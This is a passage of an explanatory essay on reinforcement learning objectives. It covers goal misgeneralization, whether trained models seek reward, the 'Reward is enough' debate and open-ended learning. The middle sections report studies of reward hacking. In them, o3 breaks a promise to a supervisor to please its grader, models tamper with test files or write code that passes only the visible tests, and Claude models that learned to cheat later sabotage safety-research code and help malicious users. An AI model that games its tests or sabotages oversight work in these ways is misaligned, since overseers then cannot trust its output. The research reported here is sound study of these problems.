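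More varied training helps without any change to the reward. In CoinRun, placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level could handle coins anywhere in the level. But the designers have to know which two goals their training has failed to separate. This is obvious in CoinRun mainly because the researchers built the ambiguity in.

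### Whether trained systems seek reward

The CoinRun agent is evidence against the common idea that reinforcement learning produces a system that wants reward. During training, a second network, the critic, estimated how much reward would follow from each situation. It gave the highest value to standing beside the wall at the end of the level, where the coin had always been. When the researchers made that wall passable, the agent ran straight through it in all 114 cases, so it was pursuing neither the reward nor the critic's estimate of it.

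The AI researcher Alex Turner offered a general explanation for such cases in 2022. Turner argued that, in policy-gradient methods, reward shapes a system's habits and does not normally become what the system seeks.

Suppose a person rewards a robot by pressing a button whenever the robot puts trash in a can. Each reward strengthens the computations the robot's network was running just before it, such as recognising trash and working out how to pick it up. The robot may later learn that the button causes the reward, but this need not change its behaviour, because it has never been rewarded for pressing the button or planning to. If the robot has come to aim for a tidy room, it even has a reason not to press the button, since doing so would train it to press buttons instead of tidying.

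Turner argues that selecting policies for high reward need not produce policies that seek reward, because training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If the goal in a maze is the only red object, a policy that seeks red objects does as well as one that seeks reward. The convergence theorems don't establish that training must eventually produce reward-seeking policies, since they assume far more exploration than a real agent could survive.

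Critics reasonably object that predicted reward directly guides the choices of a program like AlphaZero, which searches for moves with a high predicted result. Turner excludes such systems from the argument, but future systems may well plan this way.

A policy-gradient method can also produce a policy that tracks reward and behaves as if it had a plan for getting it, even though the training method has no such plan. Suppose a network chooses between two levers, and only the left one gives reward. If the reward moves to the right lever after training, a network without memory keeps choosing left. But a network that receives its recent rewards as input, and has trained through many such swaps, can switch levers after a few failures, even though its weights no longer change.

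The most important objection for language models is that they have read about rewards and graders before reinforcement learning begins, so unlike the robot, they may already have thoughts about reward for the update to strengthen. Turner has accepted this point and now considers reward-seeking more likely than in 2022, but still does not expect ordinary training to produce it spontaneously. Turner also distinguishes finding an unintended solution to a task, which is common, from tampering with the reward itself, and cites an Anthropic experiment in which Claude altered its own reward function in only 8 of 33,000 trials.

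*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, July 2026) describes a more direct test, which measured how far a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what its grader rewards. The researchers trained one copy of a model on invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and a second copy on documents with these preferences reversed. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

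They ran this test on two versions of OpenAI's o3, one saved early and one saved late in a reinforcement learning run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. The table shows the share of attempts in which each version broke its promise.

| Version of the model | Grader rewards completion | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

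The effect of the model's beliefs about the grader therefore grew from 16 percentage points to 78. A fixed habit of finishing tasks or keeping promises wouldn't change like this with what the model believes the grader prefers. This result is the best evidence so far against the view that reward produces only habits, at least for language models on coding tasks.

It doesn't show that the model valued reward for its own sake, because the measurement does not distinguish this from pleasing the grader as a means to something else. The model also followed the grader's supposed wishes without tampering with the reward, so the result does not contradict Turner's narrower prediction. The researchers concede that some unnoticed difference between the sets of documents could have influenced the results. But when they tried the method on three models they had deliberately trained to please graders,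 users or OpenAI's leadership, it identified the right target each time on a set of short programming tasks.

### Whether exploiting one reward changes behaviour elsewhere

Designers cannot solve reward exploitation by fixing one trick if models carry the habit to other tasks. Khalifa and colleagues tested whether the habit spreads by giving their models ordinary programming problems from a benchmark called HumanEval. Among solutions that passed the visible tests, the share that cheated rose from 4% to 41% for one model and from 3% to 38% for another over the imitation stage and reinforcement learning combined. The models had mostly tampered with files in Countdown-Code, but on HumanEval they wrote code that fitted only the visible tests. Khalifa and colleagues conclude that the models had learned a general disposition to exploit rewards. A language model judged which solutions cheated, and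 its agreement with human judges was good but not perfect, so the exact percentages are less reliable than the increase.

Højmark and colleagues found a similar spread in gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with public weights. In a version trained to cheat on tests, beliefs about the grader shifted behaviour by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 in the ordinary version. They measured these shifts in harmless choices of coding style unrelated to cheating.

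The effects can reach beyond programming. Khalifa and colleagues report that in 2025 experiments by MacDiarmid and colleagues, Claude models that had learned to cheat on coding tasks later cooperated with malicious users and sabotaged code for safety research. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) independently reproduced the general result in a simple open-source environment, where reward hacking made models behave worse on separate tests of misalignment. Training in environments without the loophole reduced the problem.

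An exploitable reward does not always corrupt a model. Six of the eight models in Countdown-Code never learned the exploit from reinforcement learning alone, and the boat agent had no wider behaviour to corrupt. The evidence of corruption comes from language models that do learn to exploit their reward, and it is fairly consistent.

### Inventions and exploits

Training updates don't take into account whether the designers would approve of the behaviour they strengthen. The hide-and-seek agents learned to surf on boxes through the same search that led them to build shelters, which the researchers admired. Whether the cartwheel in Half-Cheetah counts as an invention depends on what the person judging it wants, even though the policy, reward and training are the same. It is a discovery for someone who wants the fastest movement the simulator allows, but it may be useless to someone who wants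 a gait for a real robot.

A clear objective can't limit a system to the strategies its designers foresaw without also preventing it from finding better ones. Designers can add what they know about their intentions to the reward, but they won't have ruled out exploits they didn't foresee.

Inoculation prompting addresses the intention instead. Developers explicitly instruct the model to exploit the loophole during training, then remove that instruction afterwards. In Countdown-Code, this nearly eliminated cheating once the instruction was gone, though the model's real performance suffered early in training and only partly recovered. In *Shallow Beliefs*, it also reduced the wider misalignment.

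The instruction seems necessary. *Shallow Beliefs* also tried to protect models by implanting a belief through invented documents, much as Højmark and colleagues had done. The models appeared to hold the belief when tested, but reward hacking still made them more misaligned. Beliefs implanted this way may not work like ordinary ones, which is a reason for some caution about Højmark and colleagues' method too. With inoculation prompting, the exploit earns the same reward as before, but the model does less harm elsewhere if it learned the exploit as something its instructions allowed.

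## Whether one objective can produce broad intelligence

Game-playing programs stay narrow partly because their games never reward other abilities. In 2021, four researchers at DeepMind argued that a single simple reward could produce general intelligence in a richer environment.

### The argument that reward is enough

*Reward is enough* (2021), by David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton, considers which abilities a system picks up while pursuing a goal. Silver had led the AlphaGo project, and Sutton had earlier proposed the reward hypothesis, which is about whether a reward can express a goal.

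1. In a rich enough environment, only a system with many abilities can earn a high reward, even if the reward is simple.
2. A good enough learner will acquire, by trial and error, whatever abilities raise its reward.
3. In an environment like the human world, perception, language and social skill all raise reward.
4. So one simple reward could produce all of these abilities, and perhaps general intelligence.

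Their main example is a squirrel whose only reward is relief from hunger. To stay fed, it has to recognise good nuts, handle them, plan where to store them, remember where they are, and bluff to keep other animals from stealing them. The nuts vary in size and shape, and leaves or snow may cover them.

The squirrel in this example needs a broad range of abilities because it lives in a forest. If it lived in a cage where pressing a lever delivered food, the same reward would require it to learn only to press the lever. Silver and colleagues therefore think the choice of reward matters fairly little. Even a reward of 1 for each round pebble collected could lead an agent to study tides, use vehicles, persuade people to help and build a pebble-collecting company.

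Silver and colleagues' evidence from existing systems comes mostly from games. Researchers once treated openings, shape, tactics and endgames in Go as separate problems with separate objectives, and had trouble combining the solutions. AlphaZero learned all of them together from a reward for winning. But Silver and colleagues acknowledge that these games are far narrower than the natural world.

### An environment that never runs out

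A fixed reward can require endless learning, as *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning* proves with a mathematical example. The paper defines the knowledge needed to earn an average reward of ρ as

$$B_\rho = \inf_{A:\ \mathbb{E}[\bar r_\theta(A)]\, \ge\, \rho} I(\theta; A)$$

Here θ is the unknown facts about the environment, $\bar r_\theta(A)$ is the average reward for action $A$, and $I(\theta; A)$ is how much information the choice of action carries about θ. When the list of actions is fixed, the agent never needs more information than it takes to identify one of them.

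In the paper's example, the agent effectively faces an endless row of switches, whose hidden values follow a bell curve with a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 1. In each round, the agent turns on any finite number of switches and receives the sum of their values, plus some noise. About 16% of the switches have a positive value, and turning on an untested one loses one point on average. An agent that knows the values of 100 switches can earn about 8 points a round, and one that knows 1,000 can earn about 83.

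The agent always has more to learn, even though the rule for the reward never changes. This is still true if the reward can only be 0 or 1 and a higher total just makes a 1 more likely.

However, the thousandth switch requires the same kind of knowledge as the first, so the example doesn't show that one reward can require many different abilities. A reward that requires endless learning also doesn't guarantee that a learner will manage it. Thompson sampling, a standard method, randomly guesses the unknown values in a way that fits the evidence so far, then acts as if the guess were correct. It fails here because infinitely many untested switches look worth turning on under any such guess.

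### One number for several aims

In *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021), Vamplew, Smith and colleagues accept that maximising a single numerical reward could produce knowledge, learning and imitation. They doubt that it could account for the full range of perception, social intelligence, language and generalisation, because these involve conflicting aims. For example, someone trying to persuade a friend also wants to keep the friend's trust. Vamplew and colleagues propose giving the learner a separate reward for each aim.

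A single reward cannot express some trade-offs, as the theorems on expressing goals show. Vamplew and colleagues also argue that separate rewards would help an agent adapt when its priorities change. Suppose a grove offers 5 units of food and 1 of water, while a stream offers 1 of food and 4 of water. If food and water count equally, the grove is worth 6 and the stream 5. In a drought that triples the value of water, the grove is worth 8 and the stream 13. An agent that recorded food and water separately can calculate the new values immediately, but one that recorded only the totals has to visit both places again to learn them.

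This is a good reason for an agent to keep track of more than its total reward, but it can do that without receiving several rewards. The agent can also see the food and the water, and Silver and colleagues' argument allows for it learning to predict each one. An agent that maximises reward over the long run also has a reason to protect a friend's trust if losing it would reduce later reward.

A stronger argument from Vamplew and colleagues is that natural selection favours a single outcome, reproductive success, but produced animals with many separate drives, including hunger, thirst, pain and the need for social contact. Animal intelligence therefore doesn't show that a learner with one simple reward becomes intelligent, because evolution took a very long time to produce rewards that work. The designers of the simulated worm-eating bird also had to search for rewards that worked, on a small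 scale.

Silver and colleagues partly allow for this. They suggest that reproductive success may explain the brain an animal is born with, while an internal reward explains what it learns during its life. But this makes their claim less useful to a designer, who would have to find both a suitable internal reward and a suitable starting brain.

### Whether reward explains too little or too much

Silver and colleagues also describe a kitchen robot rewarded for cleanliness. They say it would need perception to tell clean utensils from dirty ones, language to predict messes from conversation, and social intelligence to encourage children to be tidier. In *Reward is not enough* (2022), Glukhov replies that the robot could instead get rid of the utensils, the pets, and the family. To prevent this, people would have to supply constraints and revise them whenever a new pet or a toddler joined the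 household.

This example mainly illustrates unwanted behaviour, since destroying a household might still take considerable intelligence. A milder version is a stronger objection to the claim about breadth. If the robot could keep the kitchen clean by locking the door, it would never need language or social skill. A rich environment therefore leads to broad ability only if it has no easy way to earn the reward, and this is harder for designers to check in richer environments.

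Glukhov also draws on economics, where models that treat people as rational maximisers of wealth often fail. Most innovators can expect little or no financial gain, and many criminals could earn more over their lives by legal means. These cases show that people don't simply maximise income, but Silver and colleagues didn't claim that they do. Their reward could be any signal, including one that reflects curiosity or status.

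That flexibility leads to the opposite complaint, that the claim fits any behaviour and so predicts nothing, because a defender can always invent a reward that the behaviour maximises. Herbert Roitblat, writing in TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021), calls the claim "so vague as to be almost meaningless" and says the paper repeats its thesis instead of offering specific evidence.

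Silver and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They agree that a reward designed to induce a behaviour, such as a reward for each grammatical sentence, can always do so. Their stronger claim is that language would also arise from a reward for something else, such as food, and that many different rewards would lead to similar abilities.

Researchers can test this version by choosing the reward and environment in advance and then looking for abilities the reward doesn't specify. The hide-and-seek experiment did roughly that, and its agents learned to use tools. But "rich" has no agreed measure. If agents in a large simulation never develop language, a defender can say that the simulation wasn't rich enough, and the paper gives no way to tell whether that is true.

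### Whether a good enough learner exists

Even if high reward requires broad ability, a learner might never acquire that ability. Silver and colleagues do not guarantee how much experience learning would take, and they acknowledge that it would fail in some environments. They also accept that a learner cannot acquire every ability through trial and error. A newborn gazelle, for example, has to run from a lion before it has had a chance to learn about lions, so evolution must provide that ability in advance, as a designer would for a machine.

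Glukhov notes that many human decisions don't allow enough repetition for this kind of learning. A person can start only a few companies in a lifetime, too few to estimate the average reward or separate skill from luck. People rely instead on customs, norms and rules of thumb. Silver and colleagues can reply that other people are part of the environment and an agent can learn by watching them. Such an agent would still owe much of its ability to what those people already knew.

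The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes raised a different problem in a 2021 post, also called *Reward is not enough*. He argued that a single reward can be a poor way to train the separate parts of a brain. A young bird learning to sing, for example, would learn slowly if finding food strengthened whatever its singing circuits had just done. Those circuits need their own signal for how good the song was. His argument doesn't rule out a single overall goal, but it suggests that a practical learner would need several internal training signals.

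### The case for having no final goal

Other researchers think broad intelligence is more likely to come from a process with no final goal. Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley, who developed novelty search, have long argued this, as has Jeff Clune, who helped develop POET. They point to evolution, science and technology, where important advances often relied on earlier developments that arose for other reasons.

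In *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (2024), Hughes, Dennis and colleagues at Google DeepMind try to make this idea precise. They imagine an observer who studies what a system produces and tries to predict what comes next. Let $\ell(t, T)$ be the error in predicting item $T$ after seeing the first $t$ items. The system is open-ended if it meets two conditions:

- **Novelty:** for any $T > t$, there is a later item $T'$ that is harder to predict, so $\mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T')] > \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$.
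- **Learnability:** seeing more items makes any given future item easier to predict, so $\mathbb{E}[\ell(t',T)] < \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$ whenever $t < t' < T$.

A television showing random static fails the novelty test because the observer soon learns everything there is to know about the static. If the television keeps switching between channels with unrelated kinds of static, it fails the learnability test because earlier channels don't help the observer predict later ones.

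Hughes and colleagues count AlphaGo as open-ended because its successive versions kept surprising expert players, who could also learn from them. AlphaGo had a fixed objective, winning, so by this definition a system can be open-ended with a fixed objective. But AlphaGo lacked generality, and Hughes and colleagues say self-play of this kind cannot by itself produce discoveries that combine ideas from distant fields.

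*An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning* objects that an agent could keep producing new and learnable behaviour without getting better at anything, so it ties open-endedness to knowledge that raises reward. The two definitions serve different purposes, because a reward determines which discoveries count as improvements, while an observer can value discoveries that nobody thought to reward.

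Without a final goal, an open-ended system working in a field as large as mathematics could spend its time on obscure theorems that nobody needs. Hughes and colleagues say nobody yet knows how to direct such a system effectively towards an objective while keeping it open-ended.

### Two networks that draw the same skull

Supporters of open-ended search also argue that a fixed target can affect how a network organises what it learns, even when the network reaches the target perfectly. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025), Kumar, Clune, Lehman and Stanley tested this with images from Picbreeder, a website where people selectively bred pictures.

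Each Picbreeder image comes from a small neural network that receives a pixel's position and its distance from the centre, and outputs the pixel's colour. A visitor saw 15 images and picked one or more as parents, and an evolutionary algorithm made new networks by changing the parents' weights and occasionally adding connections or neurons. Visitors had no assigned target, so someone breeding an egg could switch to teapots if an egg happened to start looking like a teapot.

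One line of images led to a skull. Kumar and colleagues took the network that generated the skull, converted it into a standard layered form, and gave a second network the same structure with random weights. They then trained it by gradient descent to reproduce the colour of every pixel. The two skulls looked the same, but the networks produced them differently.

In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appeared in the early layers and persisted, and different neurons corresponded to the eyes, nose and mouth. The trained network showed no symmetry until its final layer, and its neurons formed a patchwork of irregular patterns. When the researchers gradually changed single weights, some changes to the evolved network opened the skull's mouth or made it wink, while changes to the trained network only distorted the picture.

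Kumar and colleagues attribute the difference largely to the order of discovery. The skull's ancestors became symmetrical between the 20th and 36th steps, then face-like, and only later skull-like, so the skull inherited these earlier features. The trained network moved directly towards the final picture and learned the two halves separately. They argue that a network organised like the trained one would be worse at generalising, creating variations or learning something new.

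The comparison alone doesn't show that the missing target caused the difference, because the evolved network also started small and grew, and people chose its ancestors. Their taste for symmetry may explain part of the difference. In an earlier experiment, Woolley and Stanley used the same evolutionary algorithm with Picbreeder images as fixed targets, and the resulting networks had many more neurons and connections than the originals. This makes the algorithm a less likely explanation, but it doesn't separate the effect of the missing target from that of the human choices. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) recreates Picbreeder with AI models choosing the images, which should make it easier to test the possible causes separately.

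A follow-up, *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (2026), suggests that a fixed target makes good organisation harder to reach but not impossible. Do, Shah and colleagues kept the sparse wiring of a Picbreeder network, reset its other weights and trained it on the finished image. Its internal features became partly organised and tended towards symmetry. They also started from a fully connected network and repeatedly removed neurons that duplicated others, reducing the number of weights from 5,477 to 343. This also improved the organisation, but three standard ways of removing the same number of weights did not. The best number of layers for the method varied between images, and no network trained by gradient descent became as well organised as the original Picbreeder networks.

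Applying this result to reinforcement learning requires a further inference, because the skull network had to match a given output for every input, whereas a reward for winning doesn't specify which moves to make. Kumar and colleagues examined only three images closely, and their evidence about language models is indirect. GPT-3, a 2020 model, correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in all three attempts, but got the same sum wrong every time with chickens, ducks and geese. This suggests it had separate methods for adding different things. GPT-4 did not make this error, but its correct answers don't show whether it had learned one general method or covered more cases.

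### Training on many games

If breadth comes from the environment, varied training should produce broader ability. DeepMind tested this in XLand, a simulated three-dimensional world that generates landscapes and games. According to *A Definition of Open-Ended Learning for Goal-Conditioned Agents* (Sigaud, Baldassarre and colleagues, 2023), the XLand team described a process that "dynamically changes the training task distributions and training objectives" so that the agent never stops learning.

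The team's later agent, AdA, trained in a version with 25 billion possible tasks. Training favoured the tasks from which AdA could learn most, which served a similar purpose to a good opponent in self-play. According to Hughes and colleagues, AdA gradually succeeded in a wider range of environments it had never trained in, some on the first attempt and others after a few tries. They describe its ability to adapt to new tasks as human-level.

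AdA gained new abilities less often after about a month of training. Hughes and colleagues attribute this to the limited variety of tasks and the size of AdA's network. A larger network and a larger set of tasks each helped it handle more kinds of environment. This supports the view that the environment and the learner set the limit on what a system can learn.

It is less clear whether AdA counts as a success for a single objective. It trained on a vast number of games, each with its own goal, but one could also describe its reward as doing well in whatever game comes next. Silver and colleagues describe generalisation in nature this way, as one animal in one changing environment rather than a series of separate tasks. The number of objectives therefore depends partly on how one describes the training, even though the variety of situations is the same under either description. AdA's abilities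 were also limited to one simulated world, far short of learning language or science.

### Evolving the objectives themselves

XLand's designers still had to decide what kinds of games it could generate. *Habitats*, from Google DeepMind in November 2026, instead has language models invent the rewards. It keeps a population of rewards, each with a policy trained to maximise it, and tests every policy on every reward. A reward stays in the population only if its own policy beats all the others and random behaviour on it. One language model then uses the results to suggest missing kinds of behaviour, and another writes new rewards as short programs.

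The system ran in three simulated movement tasks and a card environment with no built-in goal. The two-legged Cheetah learned to gallop backwards, crawl and jump on the spot, and the card rewards progressed from sorting cards to combining patterns with rules about prime numbers. In one run, a single policy did so well on several rewards that it replaced the policies specialized for them. The language models then proposed new rewards that restored some variety.

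The team compared Habitats with two other versions, one that changed surviving rewards without a plan for the whole population and one that wrote each new reward independently. They also tested whether the policies were useful for ten card tasks that were set in advance and not used during the evolution. For each task, a new controller learned to choose among 15 finished policies.

| Method | Average score on own rewards | Diversity of behaviour | Win rate on new tasks |
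|---|---|---|---|
| Habitats | 0.853 | 0.383 | 62% |
| Changing rewards without a plan | 0.822 | 0.218 | 53% |
| Writing rewards independently | 0.747 | 0.155 | 47% |

The controllers trained for 10,000 attempts on each new task, and the win rate compares them with policies trained from scratch for 20,000. Reusing a collection of skills that the system had learned for other purposes therefore saved training on new goals. But the comparison leaves out the training needed to evolve the collection, so there is an overall saving only if people reuse it often enough. The results also come from three runs, and the new tasks were all in the card environment. The diversity scores are harder to compare, because each method's score is based on the rewards that method produced.

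Habitats still uses clear objectives. Every policy in it maximises a fixed reward that a program can compute, and the controller does the same on each new task. However, no single reward determines the whole collection of policies. The language models also supply a lot of human knowledge about which behaviours might be interesting, as the visitors to Picbreeder did.

### What each side predicts and what it has shown

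Silver and Sutton restated their position in a 2025 essay, *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. They predict that AI agents will come to learn mainly from their own experience over long periods, because agents cannot get far beyond what people already know by learning from human data. The agents' rewards would come from measurable effects in the world. A fitness assistant, for example, might be rewarded for a combination of the user's heart rate, sleep and step count, adjusted according to the user's feedback. Such a reward is more flexible than a simple one fixed in advance, and it partly answers the objection about conflicting aims.

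Both have since founded companies. Silver left DeepMind to start Ineffable Intelligence, which aims to build systems that learn from experience. Founding companies shows how seriously they take the prediction, but it isn't evidence that the prediction is right.

So far, experiments have shown that one simple reward can produce many skills within a game, and that training on varied games can produce skills that carry over to new games in the same simulated world. Neither AlphaZero nor the hide-and-seek agents learned anything like human language. Large language models, the systems with the broadest abilities, were first trained on human text, so even their mathematical discoveries of 2026 don't show that a reward could have produced the same breadth without that text.

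Hughes and colleagues also predicted that progress from training ever larger models on fixed collections of data would soon level off, which remains unsettled. They proposed combining such models with open-ended search, and the Darwin Gödel Machine and Habitats are early examples. Both have produced useful variety within a limited domain, but neither has produced general intelligence or kept making discoveries indefinitely. *Habitats* does not claim unbounded evolution, because its environments and running times were limited.
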